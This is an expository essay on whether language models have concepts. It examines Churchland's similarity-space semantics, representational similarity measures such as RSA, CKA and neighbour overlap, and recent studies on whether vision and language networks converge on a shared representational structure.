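*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even an inferential theory must include some interaction with the world. Someone who points and says "this is a cat" moves from seeing something to a claim from which other claims follow, and some of those lead to action. The patient's concept of a rash likewise begins with an itch or a red patch and ends in scratching or a visit to the clinic. A text-only model can draw inferences between claims, but it lacks the perception and action. If these are part of a concept's role, their absence is not a minor difference, even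 though Piantadosi and Hill can call them an enrichment. Models with cameras or tools have begun to acquire them.

Their examples also fail to show that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful without referents. "Aphid-sized accordion" has no referent, but it has a meaning because "aphid" and "accordion" do, and those words refer to things.

Some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence concerns distances between a model's representations, and distance is not the same as inferential role. A model might well represent "hot" and "cold" close together because they occur in such similar sentences, but nobody who understands the words infers that a hot bath is cold. Piantadosi and Hill also cite models that tell coherent stories and answer factual questions, which is better evidence about inference because it depends on how the model uses the words.

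## Similarity of concept as similarity of position in a space

The distance between two points is easy to calculate, while nobody has found an agreed way to count shared inferences. From 1989 onwards the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a concept is a region of activation space, in both brains and artificial networks, and that its distances from other regions make it the concept it is. Two thinkers then have similar concepts if their regions have similar positions. If he was right, a dermatologist's concept of a rash could be fairly close to a chatbot's without being the same, and researchers could measure how close.

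### Faces as points

Churchland illustrated the idea with a space of faces that has three dimensions, one of which is the width of the nose. Each face is a point, and its position along a dimension shows how much of that feature it has. Faces that look alike are close together. Churchland thought people probably need at least twenty dimensions for faces, but that even a few can distinguish a great many faces.

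*Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes a working network that Churchland also used as an example. Its developers, including the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell, trained it on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 of scenes without a face. It recognised the same people in new photographs with 98 per cent accuracy, and correctly judged the sex of people it had not been trained on about 80 per cent of the time. In the activation space of its middle layer, faces occupied one region and other scenes another. The region for faces was divided into a male part and a female part, each of which contained a small region for each person. Churchland called the average of the points in a region its prototype. A face halfway between the male and female prototypes was ambiguous.

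As Laakso and Cottrell (1998) note in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, the proposal is appealing partly because it fits several findings in psychology. People mostly agree about which things resemble each other, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others. We would expect all of this if related concepts were close together in the space and each category were a region with a centre.

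### The trouble with dimensions

Fodor and Lepore doubted that similarity could replace identity in a theory of meaning, and they denied that Churchland had explained what similarity is. How close two points are depends on the dimensions of the space. If a space of faces used the person's weight as a dimension instead of the width of the nose, two faces could be close together and look nothing alike. So something has to select the right dimensions. It also isn't obvious which concepts should be dimensions and which should be points. Apples could have a position in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, but red could equally have a position in a space of fruits. Fodor and Lepore suspected that Churchland allowed only sensory qualities as dimensions. That would settle which concepts are dimensions, but they found it deeply implausible. It would also make it hard to see how a text-only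 chatbot could have any concepts.

The dimensions also need a meaning. Placing apples high on a dimension represents them as red only if that dimension already stands for redness. If the dimension got its meaning from its position in another space, the same question would arise about the dimensions of that space, and so on. Churchland eventually appealed to causal relations between red things and the states that represent red. Fodor and Lepore replied that if causation can make one state stand for red, it can presumably make another stand for dogs, and then we don't need positions to explain what the concept of a dog is about. This is a good reply if positions are supposed to fix reference, but a two-factor theorist could use positions to explain only a concept's internal factor.

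Different thinkers' spaces may also have different dimensions. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara, and the second person's does not. The geometry doesn't determine how many such differences there can be before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar, because it defines closeness only for points in the same space. Fodor and Lepore add that people who share a dimension may give it different weights. One person may think that being well read matters for philosophers but hardly matters for engineers, while another thinks the reverse.

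A defender of inferential roles had to decide which beliefs belong to a concept, and Churchland seemed to face the same decision about dimensions.

### Comparing distances instead

Laakso and Cottrell replied that nobody has to match the dimensions, because it is enough to compare the distances between points. Their method has three steps:

1. Present the same items to both networks and record the activations that each item produces.
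2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of items.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The correlation is 1 if the distances in one network rise and fall exactly in step with those in the other, and about 0 if the two sets of distances are unrelated. The networks can have different numbers of units, since the method never compares a unit in one with a unit in the other.

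To try it out, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. An instrument had measured how strongly each sample reflected light of different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell kept 12 readings per sample and gave them to the networks in four encodings, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species:

- The "real" encoding gave each reading as a decimal between 0 and 1.
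- The "binary" encoding wrote each reading as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most activity in the units nearest its value.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the readings and gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit for each digit.

Even the sequential encoding carried some information about each sample's colour, because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

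Every network had three hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. The researchers trained five networks on each encoding, each from a different random starting point. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks with different encodings also matched well, with correlations above 0.8 among the real, binary and gaussian networks. Correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower.

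A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using a real encoding with 61 readings and a variant of the sequential encoding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the rest, the distances between hidden activations had an average correlation of 0.934 across networks of different sizes with the same encoding. These distances correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs (0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

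These results are good evidence that the number of units matters little, but weaker evidence that different senses lead to the same arrangement. The real and gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so these three senses were similar to begin with. Only the sequential networks had a really different sense, and in the second experiment their correlation with the real networks was about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training is the most likely reason for this low correlation. They may be right, but the result also shows that two networks can learn the same five categories and still arrange the samples quite differently.

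By 1998 Churchland relied on the distances between prototypes, and no longer took the dimensions of the space to determine what a region represents. On this account, lines drawn between all the prototypes form a solid figure, and two networks have similar concepts if their figures have a similar shape, even if one is rotated or lies elsewhere in its space. He presented the work on colour networks as a decisive answer to his critics.

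### Similar states and similar contents

Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, and they thought that he had answered a different question. The dimensions of what they call a semantic space are properties that a thinker can attribute to things, such as being red or being near Guadalajara. The dimensions of a neural space, or activation space, are neurons. The colour experiments suggest how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar neural states, but such states need not be similar in content.

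In one of their examples, somebody thinks of things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person puts rocks in the same place on these three dimensions, but she also has a dimension for how animate things are, and she believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside hers, yet their concepts of a rock don't seem very similar. Similarly, a pattern of neural activity in a small brain may have the function of making an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might do something else or nothing.

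The rock example counts against Churchland's suggestion of fitting one space inside another, but it is a weaker objection to comparing distances. If the second person thinks of rocks as animate, rocks should be closer to turtles in her space than in the first person's. The correlation between the two sets of distances would then drop, provided the list of items included some animals. If it contained only rocks, bricks and pillows, the difference would not show up. The method can therefore detect such a difference only if the experimenter includes the right items. It also gives no threshold at which two concepts of a rock are similar enough.

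Still, nothing guarantees that a distance between activations corresponds to a difference in content. It is reasonable to think that it does in the colour networks, but for reasons outside the geometry. The researchers trained every network to give the same five answers about the same samples, and each network's output depends on where a sample falls in its activation space. On a functional theory of reference, the networks therefore had states that stood for the same colours before anyone measured the distances, which add information about how each network arranges those colours.

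### Four items in two networks

Laakso and Cottrell also claimed, more strongly, that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations. A small invented example shows why this can't be right.

Network A has two units. It places cat at (0, 0), dog at (0, 1), car at (4, 0) and truck at (4, 1), so the two animals are close together and so are the two vehicles. Network B has three units and places cat at (5, 0, 0), dog at (5, 2, 0), car at (5, 0, 8) and truck at (5, 2, 8). Every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1.

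Suppose we mismatch the labels, pairing A's cat with B's car, A's dog with B's truck, A's car with B's cat, and A's truck with B's dog. The correlation is still 1, because the four points form a rectangle, and swapping a rectangle's two short sides doesn't change the distances between its corners. If distances alone determined what a point stands for, A's point for cats would stand for the same thing as B's point for cars.

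One could object that real concepts never form such a tidy figure. Churchland expected that there would usually be only one way to match two shapes. So we can make the figure lopsided by moving truck to (4, 2) in A and to (5, 4, 8) in B.

| Pair in A | Distance in A | Distance in B, correct pairing | Distance in B, swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| cat–car | 4 | 8 | 8 |
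| cat–truck | 4.47 | 8.94 | 8.25 |
| dog–car | 4.12 | 8.25 | 8.94 |
| dog–truck | 4.12 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| car–truck | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The correct pairing still has a correlation of 1, and the swapped one now has about 0.89. Of the 24 possible ways to pair the four items, only the correct one reaches 1. So Churchland's expectation holds here, and we can tell from the distances which point in B corresponds to which point in A.

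We still can't tell from these distances that any of the points is about cats. A third network could have exactly the same distances between its points for fork, spoon, saucepan and wok, and its correlation with A would also be 1. As in the permutation argument against interpretivism, the relations can stay the same while all the things they relate change.

A score of 0.89 is also worryingly high for a pairing in which every item is matched wrongly. Most of the score comes from a very coarse similarity between the networks, which is that each has two pairs of close neighbours and the pairs are far apart.

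### Two measures and what they ignore

Neuroscientists use much the same method under the name representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how researchers apply it to people and monkeys, to brains and networks, and to recordings from quite different instruments. Let xᵢ be the pattern of activity that item i produces in one system, yᵢ the pattern it produces in the other, and d the distance between two patterns. Then:

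RSA score = correlation, over all pairs of items i and j, between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The kinds of distance and correlation a researcher chooses determine which differences the score ignores. Laakso and Cottrell used straight-line distance and an ordinary correlation, so their score stays the same if one shifts, rotates, reflects or enlarges the whole arrangement of points. Dujmović and colleagues used a rank correlation in most of their studies. It compares only the order of the distances from smallest to largest, so it also ignores any stretching that keeps this order.

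The other common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put one network's activations in a table X, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and subtract from every column its own average. Do the same for the other network to get Y, keeping the items in the same order. Then:

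CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when units in one network rise and fall with units in the other across the items. We can get the same score by starting, like RSA, with a table for each network of how similar the items are to each other, then comparing the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly resizing either network's space leaves it unchanged, but stretching the space in only one direction can change it. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

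The original four items show how much the choice of measure matters. Network C is a copy of A that multiplies the second unit's activation by four, so its four points form a square and cat is equally far from dog and car. The table also includes a formula that, according to Townsend, Churchland himself proposed. For each pair of prototypes, it divides the difference between the two networks' distances by their sum. It then subtracts the average of these ratios from 1.

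| Network compared with A | Churchland's formula | RSA (straight-line distance, ordinary correlation) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which doubles every distance | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| C, which stretches one direction | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

Churchland's formula scores C as more similar to A than B is, even though only B has exactly the same shape as A. This is odd given that Churchland thought shape was what mattered, and one would at least have to rescale the networks before applying the formula. Townsend also found that the formula can conflict with the correlation of distances, and preferred the correlation. CKA has weaknesses too, such as giving 0.98 for the lopsided figure with every item wrongly paired.

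Some measures also ignore stretching, and would treat A and C as identical. One can reasonably defend this by arguing that a concept depends on what the network does with it. If one stretches a layer's activations and adjusts the next layer's connections to compensate, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, so on this view its concepts would too. Kornblith and colleagues object that the stretch isn't arbitrary, because separately trained networks tend to have their largest differences along corresponding directions in the space. They also prove that such a measure becomes useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are items, because it then gives the same result for any arrangement. For a language model whose state is a list of 2,880 numbers, an experimenter would need more than 2,880 items for the score to mean anything.

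### High scores for the wrong reasons

An RSA score can be high even when two systems respond to completely different features of the items. Dujmović and colleagues call this a mimic effect. Suppose one system sorts objects only by shininess and another only by shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both. Given pictures of such objects, the two systems would arrange them in nearly the same way.

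To see how far this could go, they trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then trained a second network on the same photographs with one pixel altered in each. The altered pixel was in one place for every dog, another for every ship, and so on. They chose these places so that if the first network placed two categories far apart, their pixels were far apart in the picture too. The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone. It sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the originals. Yet on the altered photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as it could have been between two normally trained ones.

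The same pair scored low on the unaltered photographs. Dujmović and colleagues call this dependence on the test items a modulation effect. The score on the altered photographs was also much lower when the pixels' positions didn't follow the first network's arrangement.

They repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as a network that had learned from natural images. Despite this match, it is very unlikely that the monkeys and the network had similar concepts of a chair.

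In a last study, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without using the brain data, to address the objection that nobody would arrange pixels like this by accident. They used only the way the categories were grouped, so pixels for faces and bodies were near each other and far from those for inanimate things. The resulting networks matched human brain activity as well as a normally trained network did, whereas networks with randomly placed pixels did worse. Since people usually build image collections from nested categories, colours and textures may often be grouped in the same way. The researchers don't claim to have shown that this explains any published result. They recommend testing systems on more varied sets of items, and changing one feature at a time to see which one accounts for the score.

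The problem resembles the one about cows and grass. A medical model could arrange photographs of rashes by the lighting in the clinics where they were taken. If clinics with similar lighting tend to see similar diseases, the model's arrangement would correlate with a dermatologist's.

The modulation effect makes it hard to maintain that meaning consists only in relations between representations. Someone who holds this view could accept the points above and say that the arrangement *is* the representation, so two systems with the same arrangement would represent the world alike by definition, whatever features they respond to. But the two image networks matched on one set of photographs and not on another, so whether they represented dogs alike would depend on which photographs they were shown.

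### Networks that recognise the same faces

Townsend found another way an overall score can mislead. He trained networks to recognise people from two collections of photographs. CAFE has eight pictures of each of ten people, with different expressions, and the Yale collection has eleven pictures of each of fifteen people. Some networks had 80 hidden units and others had between 5 and 25. Every group was between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on photographs he had held back.

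He correlated one network's distances with another's in three ways: over all the photographs, as Laakso and Cottrell had done; over the prototypes, one average point for each person; and over the photographs of each person separately.

| Distances compared | 80 units, CAFE | 80 units, Yale | 5–25 units, CAFE | 5–25 units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
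| Between prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look fairly similar in the top row and almost unrelated in the row below. They all place photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of different people, which is enough to produce a high correlation over all the pairs. The swapped pairing of cats and cars had a high score for the same reason. But one small network might place Anna near Ben and far from Carla, while another places her near Carla and far from Ben.

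Churchland holds that the distances between prototypes determine a concept's content. On his account, the smaller networks have quite different concepts of the same ten people, although they name those people equally well. Shared reference and good performance are therefore poor evidence that two networks' concepts have similar positions in their spaces.

Even when networks arrange things in similar ways, their arrangements may not match human judgements. Townsend picked out the faces that some of his larger networks placed closest together and furthest apart, and wasn't sure that anyone would see the resemblance. The arrangements in his colour networks did match human judgements of colour. In Churchland's example, the neat division into male and female faces came partly from the training, because the network had output units for sex and its developers had trained it to use them.

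### Who pairs the items

All these measures start from a list of items that somebody has already paired. Pairing was trivial in the colour experiments because every network received the same samples. The philosopher Francisco Garzón objected in 2003 that shared samples are unrealistic for people, who learn the same concept from different examples. Townsend suggests comparing prototypes instead. Two dermatologists' average points for hives can be compared even if they have seen different patients, as long as both have that category.

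Someone still has to decide that one dermatologist's prototype for hives corresponds to the other's. Two dermatologists can do this easily by talking to each other and looking at the same arm. To compare a dermatologist with a text-only chatbot, an experimenter would probably show the dermatologist photographs, give the chatbot words, and pair a photograph of hives with the word "hives". A high score would mean that the two have similar arrangements under that pairing. Using the score as evidence that the chatbot's state for "hives" refers to hives would be circular, because the experimenter assumed such a correspondence when she chose the pairs. She could try to recover the pairing from the distances alone, but that works only if the two systems already arrange things alike.

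## Whether separately trained networks form the same similarity structure

Laakso and Cottrell's networks could be expected to arrange colours alike, since they learned the same five answers from mostly similar inputs. Several research groups have reported that a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text also arrange things somewhat alike, even though they share neither inputs nor answers. The groups disagree about how similar the arrangements are and whether the similarity is increasing.

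### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a sufficiently capable network trained on either will recover the structure of the reality that produced them.

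Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to find a good arrangement if one exists, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of separate events. A network learns to tell whether two observations come from events that happened close together. If training succeeds completely, the similarity between the network's points for observations a and b (strictly, their inner product) equals their pointwise mutual information, give or take a constant:

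PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose "rash" and "itch" each occur in 1 per cent of passages. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01 per cent of passages. If they occur together in 0.5 per cent, that is 50 times as often, so their PMI is the natural log of 50, or about 3.9.

Suppose that every event produces exactly one photograph and one sentence, and that no two events share a photograph or a sentence. Two photographs will then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences. A network trained on the photographs and a network trained on the sentences will therefore learn the same similarities, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

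Real photographs and sentences carry partly different information. A photograph of a rash shows its exact shade, which a caption usually leaves out, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two networks' similarity structures can match only as far as their inputs carry the same information. When they gave language models more detailed captions, the models' similarity structures matched those of vision networks more closely.

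### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues first compared networks with CKA, but it showed only a weak trend. They thought it might be too strict for their purpose, because it takes into account exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They chose to compare only each item's nearest neighbours:

1. Give a set of photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model.
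2. For each item, list the k items closest to it in each network.
3. Count the items that are on both lists, and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all the items.

The result is called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both networks. If the networks are unrelated, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items and 10 neighbours each, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

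The measure does not account for how far away the neighbours are, or for anything outside the two lists, so it can give a perfect score to a bad match. In the lopsided figure with four items, pairing cat with car and dog with truck gives an overlap of 1 when k = 1, because the nearest neighbours of any two paired items are also paired with each other. Such accidents are much less likely with a thousand items.

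Huh and colleagues compared language networks with vision networks using 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision networks. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, using photographs of places, and found that the networks that could do more tasks matched one another more closely.

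The highest overlap between a language model and a vision network was about 0.16, so a photograph and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. That is about sixteen times what chance would produce but far from the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects major differences between the networks.

### Correcting for the size of the networks

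More capable networks are usually larger, and a larger network can get a higher similarity score even if it has nothing in common with the network it is compared with. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this effect to network width and depth.

If two networks have thousands of units per layer (their width) and are compared on only about a thousand items, some patterns in one will correlate with patterns in the other by chance. The CKA score of two unrelated networks therefore increases roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of items, a ratio that reached 8 in the comparisons of images and text. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n), but not on width.

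Deeper networks tend to get higher similarity scores by chance because researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 100.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random photograph, and compute the score again. They repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. Then:

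calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

An observed score below τ counts as 0. If the observed score were 0.30 and τ were 0.20, the calibrated score would be 0.125. When the observed score is the highest over all layers, each shuffled score must also be the highest over all layers. Otherwise, searching through the layers would still inflate the result.

They recalculated the scores for 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The table gives the correlation between these scores and the language model's capability. Procrustes distance, one of the measures, is how far apart two sets of points remain after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

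| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall shape was thus an effect of size, but the convergence in neighbours remained. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that different networks place the same items close together but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. They acknowledge that although calibration can show that agreement exceeds chance, there is no independent scale for judging how much agreement is a lot.

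### A larger collection of pictures

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent, and some may not be very similar to the original item. If a small collection contains only one other vehicle, both networks may place it nearest to a car because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, a vision network might place the car nearest to one photographed from the same angle, while a language model places its caption nearest to one about the same make, so the neighbours differ even though both are sensible.

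In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether separately trained networks form the same similarity structure by comparing items' nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision network, with those in OpenLLaMA, a language model. In a collection of 1,024 items, the overlap was 0.135 for the ten nearest neighbours and 0.058 for the single nearest. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008 and 0.001.

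The overlap expected between unrelated networks also falls as a collection grows. For ten neighbours among 15 million items, it is less than one in a million, so the measured overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical arrangements would agree at every level of detail, however large the collection. Pairs of networks of the same kind, such as two vision networks, kept their scores when the collection grew, so the fall in measured overlap can't be due only to the measure becoming stricter.

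When they compared the nearest 1 per cent of neighbours, so that the number compared grew with the collection, the agreement between images and text stayed steady. They conclude that the two kinds of network agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. If this holds for medicine, a vision network and a language model might both separate rashes from fractures, but the vision network might arrange the rashes by colour and the language model by cause.

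Gröger and colleagues called the agreement that survived calibration local, but Koepke and colleagues argue that an item's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand mostly reveal its coarse category. They also found that agreement with vision models levelled off for recent language models, which counts against the claim that more capable models keep converging.

### Relations without distances

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbour overlap with measures of overall shape. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while the measures of overall shape are global and depend on exact distances or similarities. So Gröger and colleagues' result could mean that networks agree locally but not globally, or that they agree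 about which items are related but not about distances.

To separate these possibilities, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used a minimum spanning tree, which joins all the items with the shortest possible total length of links and no loops. A tree for n items always has n − 1 links. The researchers draw a tree for each network and calculate the proportion of links that appear in both. They also made stricter versions of this measure and of neighbour overlap, in which a shared link or neighbour counts for less if the two networks disagree about its length:

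weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two networks' distances, after rescaling, and τ now sets how much disagreement is acceptable. If the distances differ by 1 per cent, the link has a weight of 0.99 when τ is 1, about 0.37 when τ is 0.01, and almost zero when τ is 0.0001.

After calibration, agreement about which items are related was robust both locally and globally, and it generally increased with model size. At both scales, agreement weakened and the trend with size flattened as the researchers required distances to match more closely. On this evidence, the networks match better on which items are related than on how far apart those items are, and this difference matters more than the one between local and global structure.

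Failing the strictest setting tells us little, because two concepts of a rash don't need to match to a hundredth of a per cent. The spanning tree is also partly local. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Some of the agreement between the trees could therefore come from the same local relations that neighbour overlap already measures.

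### Different training and better captions

If capable networks converge because they all learn about one reality, larger language models should agree better with vision models. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that training method matters more than size. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give similar representations to two inputs that its developers have designated as views of the same thing. They call two captions of one scene "good views" and two copies of one caption with different words hidden "bad views", because the copies share the writer's choice of words as well as the scene.

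One paper proves that joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) trained separately on images and text will learn the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, if the paired views in both media relate the same states of the world. The proof assumes that the world is finite, that every observation identifies the state that produced it, and that the best solution is unique apart from rotation. A caption doesn't identify everything in a photograph, so the theorem describes an ideal case. The paper also shows that predicting the next token amounts to training on bad views, because a passage and its continuation come from the same document.

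Their experiments are more informative about real networks. They trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia collection of 1,024 items, the encoder's neighbour overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184. The best language model they tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154, although it is about 660 times larger. On one collection of texts, a JEPA trained on good views used 21.6 million samples to match the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

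These results are evidence against size being the main cause of agreement. They also qualify the idea that the encoder learned about scenes from text alone, because someone who pairs two captions of the same scene gives the encoder information that isn't in either caption. Even a score of 0.184 means that fewer than two in ten neighbours are the same.

Captions also make a difference. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether, among 21 language models, those that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also agreed more with vision networks. The correlation was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions that people had written for a collection called DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after a language model had shortened the DOCCI descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so length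 alone doesn't explain the result. With so few models, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could be partly chance, but the positive trend on DOCCI is fairly clear.

Scores on a test of general science knowledge correlated even more strongly with agreement, at 0.73, but scores on a mathematics test had no significant correlation with it. This makes sense if the two kinds of network share mostly knowledge about things that appear in photographs.

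Herbst and colleagues also reported that, with good captions, the overlap between a language model and a vision network could exceed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for networks trained on the same kind of data. The overlap between the language model and the vision network was even higher than that between the image and text parts of CLIP, which its developers had trained to place pictures near their captions. CLIP can match a picture with its caption without giving the two the same neighbours, so success at matching doesn't guarantee a shared arrangement.

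Their findings are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, because a better language model may group 1,024 photographs more like a vision model does and still differ from it on fine distinctions within a category.

### Matching without paired items

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which caption belonged to which photograph. If two arrangements are similar enough, researchers should be able to work out the pairing from the arrangements alone.

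Suppose one table lists the distances between ten words, and another lists the distances between ten kinds of picture, on the same scale. A computer can try different ways of pairing words with pictures and give each one a cost:

cost = sum, over all pairs of words, of (distance between the two words − distance between their partners)²

The best pairing is the one with the least mismatch between the two sets of similarities. Finding it is a quadratic assignment problem. Two sets of ten items can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, and a computer can check them all. Two sets of twenty can be paired in more than two billion billion ways, so for larger sets a program has to search for a good pairing without checking every one.

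Ramidi and Scharp (2026) report in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that Schnaus and colleagues used this approach to match vision networks with language models. With ten categories, up to 100 per cent of their matches were correct. They also built a classifier without labelled pictures. It correctly sorted 51.1 per cent of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

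This partly avoids the circularity of choosing the pairs in advance, but the experimenters still chose lists of words and pictures they knew could be matched one to one. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic collections, in which one picture may have many good captions and one caption may fit many pictures. Balestriero and LeCun report that, on a 100-category test from the same work, their text encoder's five best guesses included the right category 64 per cent of the time, compared with at most 56 per cent for language models with up to 8 billion parameters.

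A few known pairs can make the problem much easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' model of early word learning, which had to match two new words with two new images. For each possible matching, it compared how similar each new word was to the known words with how similar its candidate image was to the known images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83. A learner who shares some words' referents with other speakers might use them in this way to work out what other words refer to.

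According to Ramidi and Scharp, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec in 2025, a method that converts the list of numbers one text model gives a text into the list another model would give it. Training it requires neither paired examples nor the original text. The method first maps both models' lists into a common space. The translated lists had a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. They also retained enough information for the researchers to reconstruct some of the text.

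The vec2vec work is good evidence that different internal codes can preserve much the same relations. It is weaker evidence about thinkers with different senses, because all the models processed text.

### Shared structure and content

The distances between points for animals can exactly match the distances between points for kitchen utensils, so even if two networks agreed completely, we couldn't tell from that what their states stood for. Landau and Keren argue that the Platonic hypothesis leaves out what the states stand for, because comparing two sets of activations can't solve the disjunction problem. For instance, two networks trained on the farm's photographs might agree only because both had learned to respond to grass.

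Landau and Keren distinguish a modest version of the hypothesis, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from an ambitious one, that networks increasingly recover the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues invite the ambitious reading by comparing their view to convergent realism, which holds that successful scientific theories progressively reveal how the world is. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a much weaker conclusion, that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

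They use the effects of network size as a practical example of the problem, because larger networks offer more accidental correlations. This seems to combine two different worries: that a correlation may be accidental, and that a real correlation may not settle what a network's states represent. Shuffling the captions addresses the first by showing how much agreement would arise by chance. But cows and grass really do occur together, so a correlation between a network's states and grass can survive this calibration and still leave it unclear what the states represent.

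Their remedy is to study the function of a network's states, and they even question whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task. On this approach, researchers could use neighbour overlap to decide where to look for states with the same content, but not to determine what that content is.

### Why the structures might match

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share some structure, but reject the further claim that this structure represents the fundamental level of reality. Networks trained on English and on Portuguese both place "dragon" near their words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. Words such as "if" and "the" also have stable relations to other words without seeming to stand for anything. And the same lukewarm water feels cool to one hand if it has been in hot water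 and warm to the other if it has been in cold, which suggests that some of our descriptions depend on how we perceive things.

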